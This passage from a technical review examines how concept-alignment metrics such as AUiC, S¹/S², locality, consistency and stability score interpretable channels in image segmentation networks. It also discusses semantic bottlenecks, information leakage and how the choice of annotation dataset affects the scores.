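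A score can reasonably penalise channels that match no concept. Losch and colleagues want fewer channels because that leaves less for a person to interpret, and someone who looks at a random channel in the wide layer will almost certainly find nothing recognisable. But AUiC measures how well a typical channel matches a concept, so it is a poor measure of how many concepts someone could read from the layer if they knew which channels to use.

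For their pictures, Losch and colleagues did adjust for width by showing only the 20 best-aligned channels of each layer. A top-20 version of AUiC would be useful alongside the published score. It would need separate images for choosing and scoring the channels, because the best 20 of 4,096 channels are much more likely to look good by chance than the channels of a layer that has only 20.

The paper's definition also leaves open whether K includes dead channels, but its results suggest that K excludes them. At a middle layer called stage 4, the paper compares 50-channel bottlenecks, with 18 channels active in PSPNet and 12 in MS-OCRNet. Dead channels add nothing to the sum, so dividing by 50 would limit AUiC to 0.36 in PSPNet and 0.24 in MS-OCRNet. The paper reports a score close to 0.6 at this layer, so K must exclude most of the dead channels.

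Excluding channels that never fire is reasonable, because an observer has nothing to inspect in them. But dividing by 18 instead of 50 makes the score 2.8 times as high, and it is unclear whether the same exclusion was applied to the unmodified layers.

### Totals instead of averages: S¹ and S²

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, adapted AUiC to avoid dividing by the number of channels, because they wanted to compare sets of directions in the same layer that could differ in size. One set had 512 directions and another had 660. They paired each direction with a threshold θ to form a detector.

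Their first score, S¹, counts the detectors that reach each overlap threshold ξ and integrates the count over ξ from 0 to 1. It uses plain IoU instead of balanced IoU. Their second score, S², does the same with the number of distinct concepts among those detectors, which turns Network Dissection's count into an area under a curve.

Both integrals simplify in the same way as AUiC. Write φᵢ for the IoU of detector i with its assigned concept. The detector counts at every threshold up to φᵢ, so it contributes φᵢ to the area:

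S¹ = Σ φᵢ, summed over detectors.

For S², a concept counts for as long as at least one of its detectors passes. It therefore drops out when ξ exceeds the IoU of its best detector:

S² = Σ (highest φᵢ among the detectors assigned to concept c), summed over the concepts that have a detector.

To compare these with AUiC, return to the five-channel layer and suppose that its concepts are so small that the complement IoU is practically 1. The plain IoUs are then about 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. Let the first two channels both match "wheel" and the third match "wood", and use the same masks for every score:

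| Layer | AUiC | S¹ | S² | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original five channels | 0.28 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2 |
| without the two unmatched channels | 0.47 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2 |
| without the weaker wheel channel | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| with a copy of every channel | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2 |

Of the three areas, only S² stays the same in all four rows. It also distinguishes strong matches from weak ones, unlike the number of unique detectors. The difference between S¹ and S² is the total IoU of the redundant detectors, so the two scores are equal when every detector has its own concept. The scores were equal for the set of 660 directions because a supervised method had trained each direction on a different concept.

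S¹ favors wide layers, whereas AUiC favors narrow ones. A layer with 4,096 channels that each have an IoU of 0.02 gets an S¹ of about 82, while a layer of 20 perfect detectors gets only 20. AUiC would give the wide layer at most 0.02 and the narrow one 1. S² limits this effect by counting each concept only once, though a wide layer still has more channels that could detect it well.

Because the integral starts at 0, S¹ also counts overlap that occurs by chance. Two unrelated masks that each cover 30% of the pixels have an IoU of 0.18, and S¹ would count all of it. The amount of chance overlap depends on the size of the masks, and therefore on θ. Doumanoglou and colleagues set θ for ordinary channels with Network Dissection's 0.5% rule, but their method learns θ for new directions. A difference in S¹ between the ordinary channels and the new directions can therefore reflect the thresholds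 as well as the directions.

They use data more carefully than the AUiC paper does, assigning each detector a concept on the training part of Broden and calculating its IoU on the validation part.

### Averaging over labels

Averaging over channels makes even less sense when a layer has thousands of channels and the dataset labels only a few dozen concepts. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHT*, faced this problem with a model that splits images into 8,192 learned concepts. They built it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by adding a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites the activations at each image patch as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Here about 12 of the 8,192 directions are active at a patch, and each can serve as a channel. (They later renamed the model CFM, for Concept Foundation Model.)

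They adapted their scores from *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025). Two of them take an average over the annotated labels:

- Locality takes each image that contains a label, finds the channel with the highest IoU in that image, and averages these IoUs over the images and then over the labels.
- Consistency averages a channel's IoU with a label over every image where either one is present, then picks the best channel for the label. Images with only one of the two count as 0. The final score is again the average over labels.

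Locality chooses the best channel for each image before averaging over images, while consistency chooses a single channel after averaging. Suppose two photos contain wheels. Channel A has an IoU of 0.8 with the wheels in the first photo and 0 in the second, and channel B has the reverse. Locality is 0.8, because each photo has a good channel. Consistency is 0.4, because no single channel works for both. If each channel also fires in two photos without wheels, consistency drops to 0.2 but locality stays at 0.8.

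Consistency is therefore closer to what people usually mean by a wheel detector. It resembles S² divided by the number of labels, with two differences. One channel can be the best match for several labels, and the IoU is an average over images instead of a ratio of dataset totals. Unmatched channels don't lower locality or consistency.

The third score, impurity, uses entropy to measure how widely a channel's activation spreads over the labels in an image, averaged over channels. A channel that activates only within one label scores 0, and one that splits its activation equally between two labels scores 0.69 (with natural logarithms). For this score, Wittenmayer and colleagues count the background as a label and leave out channels that are active in very few images.

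INSIGHT was compared with four other methods on PartImageNet, which labels parts of objects, and COCO-Stuff, which labels objects and surroundings such as grass or sky. Locality and consistency are given in percent. Higher is better for both, while lower is better for impurity.

| Score and dataset | INSIGHT | PatchSAE | MSAE | DN-CBM | SALF-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locality, PartImageNet | 44.3 | 32.2 | 20.9 | 18.7 | 16.4 |
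| Locality, COCO-Stuff | 44.5 | 34.6 | 20.0 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| Consistency, PartImageNet | 15.3 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| Consistency, COCO-Stuff | 13.1 | 12.7 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Impurity, PartImageNet | 0.333 | 0.353 | 0.833 | 0.761 | 0.841 |
| Impurity, COCO-Stuff | 0.539 | 0.663 | 1.198 | 1.235 | 1.143 |

INSIGHT comes first on every measure. Its lead over PatchSAE is large for locality but small for consistency, especially on COCO-Stuff. DN-CBM and MSAE describe whole images and have no activation maps, so Wittenmayer and colleagues had to trace the two methods' concepts back to pixels with a separate attribution method. That extra step may account for some of the low scores of DN-CBM and MSAE.

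Variants of INSIGHT show how easily the three scores can diverge. Wittenmayer and colleagues trained them on a smaller dataset, so the standard version's numbers differ slightly from those above. The first number in each cell is for PartImageNet and the second is for COCO-Stuff.

| Variant | Locality | Consistency | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard (12 active channels per patch) | 43.4 / 44.3 | 15.4 / 13.2 | 0.338 / 0.536 |
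| 6 active channels | 39.9 / 41.4 | 16.0 / 14.5 | 0.355 / 0.552 |
| 128 active channels | 50.2 / 48.9 | 13.1 / 11.4 | 0.332 / 0.557 |
| older type of autoencoder (L1) | 48.0 / 47.4 | 2.8 / 2.3 | 0.688 / 1.200 |
| no pooling of similar patches | 43.2 / 44.6 | 11.8 / 8.1 | 0.219 / 0.449 |

Locality rises with the number of active channels while consistency falls, probably because more active channels provide more masks to choose from in each image, so one of them will fit well by chance. In the extreme case, the L1 autoencoder beats the standard version on locality, yet almost none of its channels follow the same label from image to image. A high locality score is therefore weak evidence that a layer has stable detectors, and INSIGHT's narrower lead in consistency is more informative.

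Low impurity can also be misleading. The version without pooling has the purest channels in the table but worse consistency than the standard version. Without pooling, each patch keeps its own noisier features, so channels may fire on smaller, more scattered regions. A channel that fires on a single patch can easily stay within one label without covering much of it.

A sensible channel can also score as impure if the labels are finer than its concept. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes* gives the example of a wheel channel in a dataset that labels rims and tyres separately. The caveat is correct, though it favours the paper's own model, which came first on every measure except purity. In the same comparison, the method with the purest concepts had the lowest IoU with the labelled parts.

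### Stability when the activation threshold changes

All of these scores fix θ before measuring overlap. AUiC uses the best θ for each channel, so a channel can score well even if moving θ slightly would ruin the match. Losch and colleagues therefore propose a second score, stability S, which measures how well the match persists as θ varies.

For each channel they keep the concept that AUiC assigned and integrate the balanced IoU over θ. Write aₖ for the result. They then calculate the same area as for AUiC, with aₖ in place of bₖ, and divide it by AUiC. The integral over ξ simplifies as before, leaving

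S = Σ max(0, aₖ − 0.5) / Σ max(0, bₖ − 0.5).

An ideal channel responds to one concept and not even weakly to any other, so aₖ equals bₖ and S is 1. If a channel responds strongly to wheels and weakly to roads, a low θ will mix the two, and aₖ will be smaller than bₖ. Losch and colleagues would call this channel inspectable but not stable.

The paper doesn't specify the range of θ. For aₖ to equal bₖ in the ideal case, the range must have length 1, or the integral must be divided by the range's length. But activations in an ordinary layer can have any scale, and the range's endpoints strongly affect the result.

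The channel from the earlier table shows how strongly S depends on which thresholds are averaged. Its balanced IoU was 0.495, 0.711, 0.731, 0.602 and 0.005 as θ fell from above every activation to below every activation. If these five thresholds were evenly spaced and stood for the whole range, aₖ would be their average balanced IoU, 0.509. S would then be 0.009/0.231, or about 0.04, even though the channel matches reasonably well at three of the five thresholds. Adding one more threshold at the bottom, where the channel is on everywhere, would lower the average below 0.5 and make S exactly 0.

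Losch and colleagues report similarly low values for ordinary layers. The table gives their averages over datasets for three layers, from early to late.

| Type of layer | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.099 |
| plain bottleneck | 0.004 | 0.069 | 0.082 |
| bottleneck trained on labelled concepts | 0.047 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| one-hot bottleneck | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.947 |

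The one-hot layers score so high because each channel's mask, and therefore its overlap, is the same for every θ between 0 and 1. In theory S should be exactly 1. Interpolating the maps to the size of the annotations creates some values between 0 and 1, which could explain why the measured score is lower, as could including θ = 1 in the range.

A binary channel with a balanced IoU of 0.51 at every θ barely matches its concept, yet its stability S is still 1. The score of about 0.94 therefore confirms that the outputs are binary, but it is no evidence that they correspond to concepts. AUiC is needed to test that.

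Losch and colleagues also tested whether the concept-trained bottleneck would be more stable with softmax, a function that turns a layer's outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. S doubled to 0.20, but AUiC fell by two thirds, to 0.07. They conclude that softmax increases stability without improving alignment.

But AUiC is the denominator of S, so a fall in AUiC raises S even if the numerator stays the same. Multiplying S by AUiC gives the numerator, the area that remains when θ varies. If both figures come from the same layer and data, this area was about 0.10 × 0.21 = 0.021 before softmax and 0.20 × 0.07 = 0.014 after it. In that case, the matches became worse both at their best thresholds and on average over θ, and S rose only because AUiC fell by a larger proportion than the numerator.

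## What the score showed in street-scene segmentation networks

Losch and colleagues built AUiC to find out whether semantic bottlenecks make a network easier to inspect. A bottleneck is useful only if the network still segments well and the bottleneck's channels match concepts better than the original layer's did, so they report AUiC alongside segmentation mIoU.

### Two networks and three positions

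The two networks, PSPNet and MS-OCRNet, assign each pixel in a street scene to one of 19 classes, such as road, building, car or rider. The photos come from the Cityscapes dataset, which has 2,975 training images and 500 validation images. Both networks start with ResNet-101, a convolutional network that processes an image in successive stages. PSPNet then pools activations over regions of several sizes, so the activations at each location also reflect the wider scene. MS-OCRNet instead adds a module that combines several image scales and takes account of the objects around each pixel.

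Losch and colleagues trained both networks with the same simple recipe and reached a segmentation mIoU of 77.6% with PSPNet and 79.6% with MS-OCRNet. MS-OCRNet's best reported score is 85.1%, but that required extra training data. They then inserted bottlenecks at early (after stage 3), middle (after stage 4), and late positions (after the pooling module, or "pyramid", in PSPNet and after stage 5 in MS-OCRNet).

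### Two kinds of bottleneck

The supervised bottleneck has 70 channels, 11 for materials such as brick and rubber and 59 for parts such as a car's wheel or a person's arm. Losch and colleagues picked these by hand from the 377 parts and materials in Broden+, a collection of labelled images related to Broden. They left out whole objects because a "car" channel, for example, would just move the segmentation task to an earlier layer, as Losch, Fritz and Schiele had explained in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (2019).

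Each of the 70 channels is a weighted sum of the original layer's channels, so it is a learned direction. The bottleneck first learns its concepts from Broden+ while the rest of the network stays fixed. The bottleneck is then frozen while the later layers learn to segment Cityscapes from its outputs, so the segmentation task doesn't change what the concept channels detect.

The unsupervised bottleneck needs no concept labels. It also computes weighted sums, but divides them by a temperature T and applies softmax. Lowering T widens the gap between outputs. For example, two channels with weighted sums of 2 and 1 get outputs of 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at T = 0.1. T falls from 1 to 0.01 during training, while the bottleneck and the later layers learn the segmentation task together. After training, Losch and colleagues replace softmax with a rule that sets the largest output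 to 1 and the rest to 0.

Some versions have several groups of channels side by side. A "2 × 10" bottleneck has two groups of ten, so two channels are on at each location.

Switching to the hard rule also tests whether the network had learned to rely on one channel per group. With the falling temperature, the switch lowered segmentation mIoU only from 74.7% to 73.3% for a 4 × 50 bottleneck at PSPNet's stage 3. When Losch and colleagues kept T at 1 and instead penalised outputs that were spread over many channels, the same switch cut mIoU from 74.0% to 36.7%.

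### How well the networks still segmented

They trained unsupervised bottlenecks of several sizes at each position and chose one for the AUiC comparison. The table gives segmentation mIoU in percent for the chosen bottleneck and the best one.

| Network and position | Original channels | Supervised | Unsupervised, chosen for AUiC | Unsupervised, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, stage 3 | 512 | 76.4 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
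| PSPNet, stage 4 | 1,024 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| PSPNet, pyramid | 4,096 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 77.5 |
| MS-OCRNet, stage 3 | 512 | 78.2 | 76.0 | 77.4 |
| MS-OCRNet, stage 4 | 1,024 | 77.8 | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| MS-OCRNet, stage 5 | 2,048 | 77.3 | 77.4 | 78.0 |

The supervised bottlenecks reduce performance by at most 2.9 points, which is impressive for a layer that replaces up to 4,096 channels with 70. The best unsupervised bottlenecks also come close to the baselines, except at PSPNet's stage 3.

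The unsupervised networks that Losch and colleagues scored with AUiC are not the ones that segment best. At PSPNet's pyramid, for example, the best segmentation result, 77.5%, came from a 1 × 50 bottleneck, but the AUiC score is for a 2 × 10 bottleneck that reached 75.4%. The chosen networks lost between 2.2 and 5.9 points. Losch and colleagues chose them for the best balance between segmentation mIoU and AUiC, so the selection favours a high AUiC.

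### Cityscapes-Parts

Computing AUiC requires concept annotations. Broden has hundreds of concepts, but most of its images look nothing like street scenes. Cityscapes does contain street scenes, but its 19 classes are the network's own outputs and don't include parts such as wheels or windows.

Losch and colleagues therefore made a new dataset, Cityscapes-Parts, by annotating 100 randomly selected Cityscapes images with 40 concepts. They divided vehicles into parts such as wheels, headlights and windows, and people into head, torso, arms and legs. They separated plain road from cobbles and road markings, and labelled things that often block the view of buildings, such as advertisements.

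This was a big improvement on the set in an earlier short version of the study. *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, by Losch, Fritz and Schiele, had used 11 coarsely annotated images with 38 concepts. With so few images, a channel's best match could easily depend on one or two photos.

### The AUiC scores

Losch and colleagues chart the scores and give rounded figures for the main comparisons in the text, without separating the two networks. The Cityscapes-Parts row comes from the earlier version, which tested only PSPNet.

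| Annotations | Position | Unmodified layer | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes classes | middle | 0.05 | – | almost 0.6 |
| Cityscapes classes | late | 0.1 | – | 0.6 |
| Cityscapes-Parts | middle and late | under 0.1 | over 0.3 | – |
| Broden | late | under 0.05 | up to 0.2 | below supervised |

Supervised bottlenecks beat the unmodified layers at every position and on every set of annotations, and they had the highest scores on Broden. Their Broden scores are partly due to overlapping labels, because Broden and Broden+ take their part and material labels from the same collections. Even so, a score of 0.2 is modest for a layer whose 70 channels all learned from labelled concepts.

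The unsupervised bottlenecks did best on the Cityscapes classes, and their score of almost 0.6 at stage 4 is very high. For a single class, the rescaled value that AUiC averages equals the IoU plus the complement IoU minus 1, so it can't exceed the IoU. If we treated the network's final class predictions as a layer and matched each prediction to its own class, their AUiC therefore couldn't exceed the segmentation mIoU, which is 0.72 for PSPNet and 0.76 for MS-OCRNet with the stage 4 bottlenecks. The bottleneck channels reach about four fifths of that limit, even though several layers still follow them.

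The unsupervised bottleneck therefore largely represents the network's output classes at an earlier layer. The activation maps are consistent with this. In one MS-OCRNet bottleneck at stage 5, individual channels respond to road, buildings, people, riders, and bicycles or motorcycles. Losch and colleagues also note that the channels at stages 4 and 5 seem to have the same meanings, with sharper outlines at stage 5. This makes the layer easy to read, but a channel that already means "car" does little to explain why the network classified something as a car. The supervised channels for wheels and windows are more useful for that, despite their lower scores.

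### The early layer

At stage 3, only the supervised bottleneck improved AUiC. The unsupervised bottleneck had on-or-off outputs, as it did at stage 4. It reduced the original 512 channels to 33 active ones in PSPNet and 17 in MS-OCRNet, but these channels didn't match concepts any better than the originals.

The stage 3 result partly addresses a problem with the other comparisons. AUiC tends to favour narrow layers, and the bottlenecks are much narrower than the layers they replace. The ideal control would be a plain bottleneck of the same width. Losch and colleagues trained such layers for their stability test but don't discuss the layers' AUiC. The stage 3 result does show that a narrow layer with one active channel per group doesn't automatically score well. Some of the gain at stage 4 therefore probably comes from what the channels represent, although the stage 4 bottlenecks were also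 narrower, with 18 and 12 active channels.

The researchers suggest that early layers may need to spread information over many channels, and their experiments with different group sizes support this. With a smaller batch size, which lowered PSPNet's baseline to 76.2%, one group of 50 channels at stage 3 gave a segmentation mIoU of 61.8%, while three groups of 20 gave 68.7%. Using several groups made much less difference at later positions.

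### Six-fold, twelve-fold or four-fold?

The abstract of the 2021 paper reports an improvement in AUiC of up to six-fold. That matches the late layer, where the score rises from 0.1 to 0.6. At stage 4, however, the score rises nearly twelve-fold, from 0.05 to almost 0.6, so the abstract's figure is too low.

The earlier versions' headline figure also conflicts with a reported result. The abstract of the 2020 conference paper by Losch and colleagues gives an increase of "up to four-fold", as does the short version. But the short version also reports a rise from 0.05 to over 0.4 at PSPNet's stage 4, which is more than eight-fold. The four-fold figure may again describe the late layer. The larger headline figure in 2021 reflects a higher score for the unsupervised bottlenecks, but the newer study also added MS-OCRNet and different bottleneck sizes, so comparing the two figures doesn't show progress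 on a fixed test.

The score rose by about half the scale, which is more informative than any of these ratios. The ratios mean little because they depend heavily on a baseline close to zero. If the unmodified stage 4 layer had scored 0.04 instead of 0.05, the improvement would have been fifteen-fold instead of twelve-fold.

### What else a concept channel can carry

AUiC measures where a channel is on, but later layers receive the channel's exact value. Suppose a "rubber" channel outputs 5.1 on car tyres, 5.6 on bicycle tyres and 0 everywhere else. With θ at 4, it detects rubber perfectly and gets the highest possible AUiC score. But later layers can use the difference between 5.1 and 5.6 to tell cars from bicycles, and someone who reads the channel as "rubber" would miss this.

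This is called leakage, and researchers have mostly studied it in concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict a set of labelled concepts and then predict the class from them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses mutual information, I, to distinguish two forms. Here Cᵢ is the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the class. In task leakage, the representation reveals more about the class than the true label would, so I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). In inter-concept leakage, the representation reveals more about another concept than the true label would.

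When Losch and colleagues added softmax to the outputs of the supervised bottlenecks, segmentation mIoU at PSPNet's pyramid fell from 74.7% to 43.0%. This drop is a possible sign of leakage. Softmax pushes most low scores close to zero, which makes small differences between them hard to use, so we would expect a large drop if the later layers had relied on those differences.

A 2019 experiment also suggests leakage. Losch and colleagues compared bottlenecks built from concepts relevant to street scenes with bottlenecks built from irrelevant ones. The relevant concepts gave better pixel accuracy in small bottlenecks, but with 86 concepts the difference was negligible. The meanings of 86 irrelevant concepts seem unlikely to be enough to segment a street, so the later layers probably derived the classes from the exact pattern of scores. However, pixel accuracy can be high even when segmentation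 is poor, because large classes like road dominate it. A bottleneck with only six concepts got 82.1% of pixels right with a segmentation mIoU of 26.0%.

Recent work on image classifiers shows that leakage can account for a drop this large. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) compared soft bottlenecks, which pass on continuous values, with hard ones, which pass on only 0 or 1. On a dataset with 40 concepts for 158 classes, the soft models classified 71% to 75% of images correctly and the hard ones 9% to 10%. A classifier given the true concept labels reached only about 12%, so most of the soft models' accuracy had to come from something other than the concepts.

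The 70 street-scene concepts are incomplete too. Cityscapes has classes for poles, fences, traffic lights and traffic signs, but the bottleneck has no channel for any of them or their parts. This makes later layers more likely to rely on any extra information that passes through the bottleneck, but it doesn't prove leakage, because they could recognise a pole as a thin vertical strip of metal.

Still, leakage is unlikely to explain the whole fall to 43.0%. AUiC fell by two thirds, so softmax also damaged the concept channels. Softmax makes each channel depend on the others in its group, which can change the order of a channel's values. If the order had stayed the same, AUiC would have too, because θ would have moved with the values. Where a pixel shows none of the listed parts, the 59 part channels still have to add up to 1, so some of them must respond to parts that aren't there.

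The 31.7-point drop in PSPNet is also larger than the drop from rounding concept scores in a similar study. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise 200 bird species from the concept scores of two popular types of bottleneck. Replacing continuous scores with binary ones lowered accuracy by between 0.1 and 13.5 points. The comparison is only rough because segmentation and bird classification are different tasks.

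A better test would replace each channel's values with 0 below its best θ and 1 above it, then retrain the later layers. AUiC would stay the same because the masks wouldn't change, so any loss in segmentation mIoU would come from information that AUiC doesn't measure. Some of that information would be legitimate, such as the network's confidence that a wheel is present, but the test would at least give an upper limit on leakage through exact values.

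### Leakage without decimals

Binary concept scores can still leak class information. When Saralajew and colleagues trained their models on labels that were identical for every image of a species, a probe could predict the species from binary scores almost as well as from continuous ones. A model could score well on "curved beak" by recognising the species from the whole bird. Limiting the concept detectors to small image patches lowered the probe's accuracy from 72% to 43%, so a large share of the class information had come from the wider image.

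PSPNet's pyramid also mixes information from across the scene, and it shows signs of a similar effect. In the 2019 paper, Losch and colleagues set all positive scores for building-related concepts to zero. The IoU for buildings fell from 91.4% to 0 with the bottleneck at stage 4, but only to 25.5% with the bottleneck at the pyramid, so other channels, or the negative scores left in place, still carried some information about buildings.

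Even in the unsupervised bottlenecks, a channel's best-matching class doesn't fully describe how the network uses that channel. MS-OCRNet's stage 4 bottleneck had a single group with only 12 active channels, so each location could send one of 12 signals. If the later layers had translated each signal into a class, the network could have predicted at most 12 of the 19 classes, and its segmentation mIoU could not have exceeded 12/19, or 63%. It reached 75.9%, so the later layers must have combined signals from several locations.

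Whether leakage is a problem depends on the purpose of the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the concepts are incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model with a large side channel for other information classified 73.3% of images correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to avoid leakage. With suitable training, the leaky model still responded well when a person corrected its concepts.

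That is a good argument for accepting leakage in a model meant to be accurate and correctable, but it is less helpful for inspection. Losch and colleagues want a person to be able to read the information that all later results depend on, and leakage hides part of it. The networks could have a high AUiC and a high segmentation mIoU while getting some of their accuracy from information that no concept label describes.

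### Which measures later work uses

Later studies of bottlenecks measure leakage directly, but they have not taken up AUiC. CBM-Bench brings together measures for bottleneck models, and AUiC is not among them, although Schiele is a co-author of both papers. Alshami and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as one of the origins of bottleneck models. For models trained on labelled concepts, they use these measures:

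| Property | Measure |
|---|---|
| grounding | how much of the evidence for a concept lies inside its annotated area, and whether the model notices when an edited image swaps one attribute for another |
| leakage | how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than its true label does |
| purity | how much better a concept's best-matching channel fits than the second-best |
| completeness | how quickly accuracy changes as concepts are removed or restored in order of importance |
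| coherence | how similar the highlighted regions for a concept look across images |

Other recent papers use similar evaluations. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both task leakage and inter-concept leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses concept accuracy, class accuracy, two impurity scores and the area under the curve that shows how accuracy changes as a person corrects more concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a test with shuffled concepts, on which a model that relies on what its concepts mean should do no better than chance.

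A likely reason for not using AUiC is that most of these models output one number per concept for a whole image, so there is no activation map to compare with a mask. CBM-Bench instead uses attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a concept's score, and measures the share of positive attribution inside the annotated area.

This brings back the size bias that AUiC was meant to remove. If attribution were spread evenly over the image, a concept's score would equal the share of the image it covers. In CBM-Bench's Pascal-Part dataset, the average part covers about 5.4% of the image, and the six supervised models scored between 5.6% and 7.4% with the main attribution method. These scores are close to what a model with no localisation would get, though Alshami and colleagues describe them as poor localisation.

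The purity score fixes a weakness of AUiC. If two channels detect the same concept equally well, both get full credit under AUiC, but the concept's purity score is 0.

Low leakage doesn't guarantee that a model's concept scores explain its predictions, either. In *Measuring What Matters*, one model has almost no leakage because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

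## How the choice of concept annotations changes the score

Losch and colleagues' unsupervised bottlenecks had the highest AUiC on the Cityscapes classes, but their supervised bottlenecks had the highest on Broden. The layers and the metric were the same, so the change of annotated dataset reversed the ranking. Cityscapes and Broden differ in both their concepts and their photos, so it's hard to tell which difference was responsible. The score can also depend on whether the labels are outlines drawn by people, tags for whole images or masks produced by another neural network.

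### Concepts that nobody labelled

A channel can only match a concept that has been annotated. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a channel in a scene classifier that fires on cradles, buses and fire escapes. It detects vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label. A score based on single Broden concepts gives this channel partial credit for whichever railed object it overlaps most, and the resulting label is misleading. A channel that detects something unrelated to any labelled concept would get no credit.

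Adding a missing label can't lower AUiC, provided the images and the existing labels stay the same. The score bₖ of a channel is its highest balanced IoU over the concept list C. If a longer list C′ contains everything in C, the old winner is still available, so

max over C′ ≥ max over C.

AUiC averages the terms 2 × max(0, bₖ − 0.5), and none of them falls when bₖ rises. This argument holds even if the new concepts are meaningless, so adding random blobs to the list would also leave AUiC unchanged or raise it.

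Other scores can fall when labels are added. Suppose one channel matches "head", another matches "torso", and someone adds "person", which fits both slightly better. Both channels switch to "person", so S² drops and the number of unique detectors falls from two to one. Locality and consistency average over labels, so they fall whenever the new labels are harder to match than the old ones.

Many Broden concepts are hard to predict from a network's features. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers to predict each concept from the features of ResNet18, an image classifier. They measured average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above those without it, and adjusted it for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts, compared with 37.5% for the classes of a scene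 classifier.

### How much of the score is luck

A longer list of concepts also gives every channel more chances to match something by accident. Suppose a channel that detects nothing has a 1% chance of reaching some score with any one concept, and the concepts are independent. Its chance of reaching that score at least once is 33% with the 40 concepts of Cityscapes-Parts and 99.9% with the 729 that AUiC uses from Broden. Raw scores from lists of different lengths are therefore not comparable without a chance baseline.

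One way to build a baseline is to shuffle the labels. Keep the activation maps as they are, but pair each photo's maps with the annotations of another photo. Move all of a photo's labels together, so that concepts keep their sizes and still occur in the same combinations. (In Broden, swap only within a source collection, because the collections have different kinds of labels.) Then rerun the whole procedure, including the search for θ and for the best concept, and average the result over many shuffles. If the real AUiC is A and the shuffled one is A₀, then

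(A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect layer. Say a layer scores 0.20 on a long list whose baseline is 0.08, and another scores 0.17 on a short list whose baseline is 0.02. After the correction they have 0.13 and 0.15, so the order flips.

This shuffle keeps information about position. Roads are at the bottom of nearly every street photo, so a channel that fires on the lower third of any image would match "road" about as well after the shuffle as before. The correction removes that channel's credit, which seems right, but a channel that really detects roads would lose some credit too.

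An untrained network gives a different kind of baseline. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides each channel's nonzero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searches for the combination of up to three concepts that best fits each range. In untrained networks, every range got a similar label, a union of colours or very common things, such as "black OR blue OR grey". The paper calls these default labels. In a trained ResNet18, 93% of the weakest ranges also got default labels, but none of the strongest did.

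Yet the weakest ranges had the highest IoU, averaging 0.27 against 0.09 for the strongest. Chance could explain nearly all of the weakest ranges' score. Two unrelated masks covering 34% and 54% of the pixels have an expected IoU of 0.26, and the overlaps that La Rosa and colleagues report for the weakest range are about what such masks would produce. Ranking activations by plain IoU would therefore put the least informative ones first. AUiC avoids this particular mistake because balanced IoU corrects for chance overlap between large masks.

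An untrained network is useful for finding out how much of a score comes from training. It isn't a pure chance baseline, because its random filters still respond to colour and brightness.

### The same channels on different photos

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the photos matter by labelling the channels of one scene classifier twice with Network Dissection. They used ADE20K (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), both of which are parts of Broden. Of 123 channels, 60 got very different labels. Here are five of the ten examples they list:

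| Channel | Label from ADE20K | Label from Pascal | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |

Changing the annotations changes the scores as well as the names. The mean IoU over the ten examples is 0.079 with ADE20K and 0.186 with Pascal. These ten may not be typical, but a layer made of them would look more than twice as inspectable with Pascal, even though the network is the same.

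Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the concept chosen for a channel on one dataset usually had an IoU below 0.04 on the other, which suggests that the labels don't differ just because the channel detects two things. They suspect the labels differ because the datasets have different contents. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images. IoU is sensitive to this because its denominator includes everywhere the channel fires. A channel that fires on dogs and sometimes on carpets will have a high IoU for "dog" where dogs are common, but a low one where most of the activation comes from carpets.

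Learned directions have the same problem. For each of 32 concepts reasonably common in the two datasets combined, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one direction per dataset to separate images with the concept from images without it. The directions separated the images well, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

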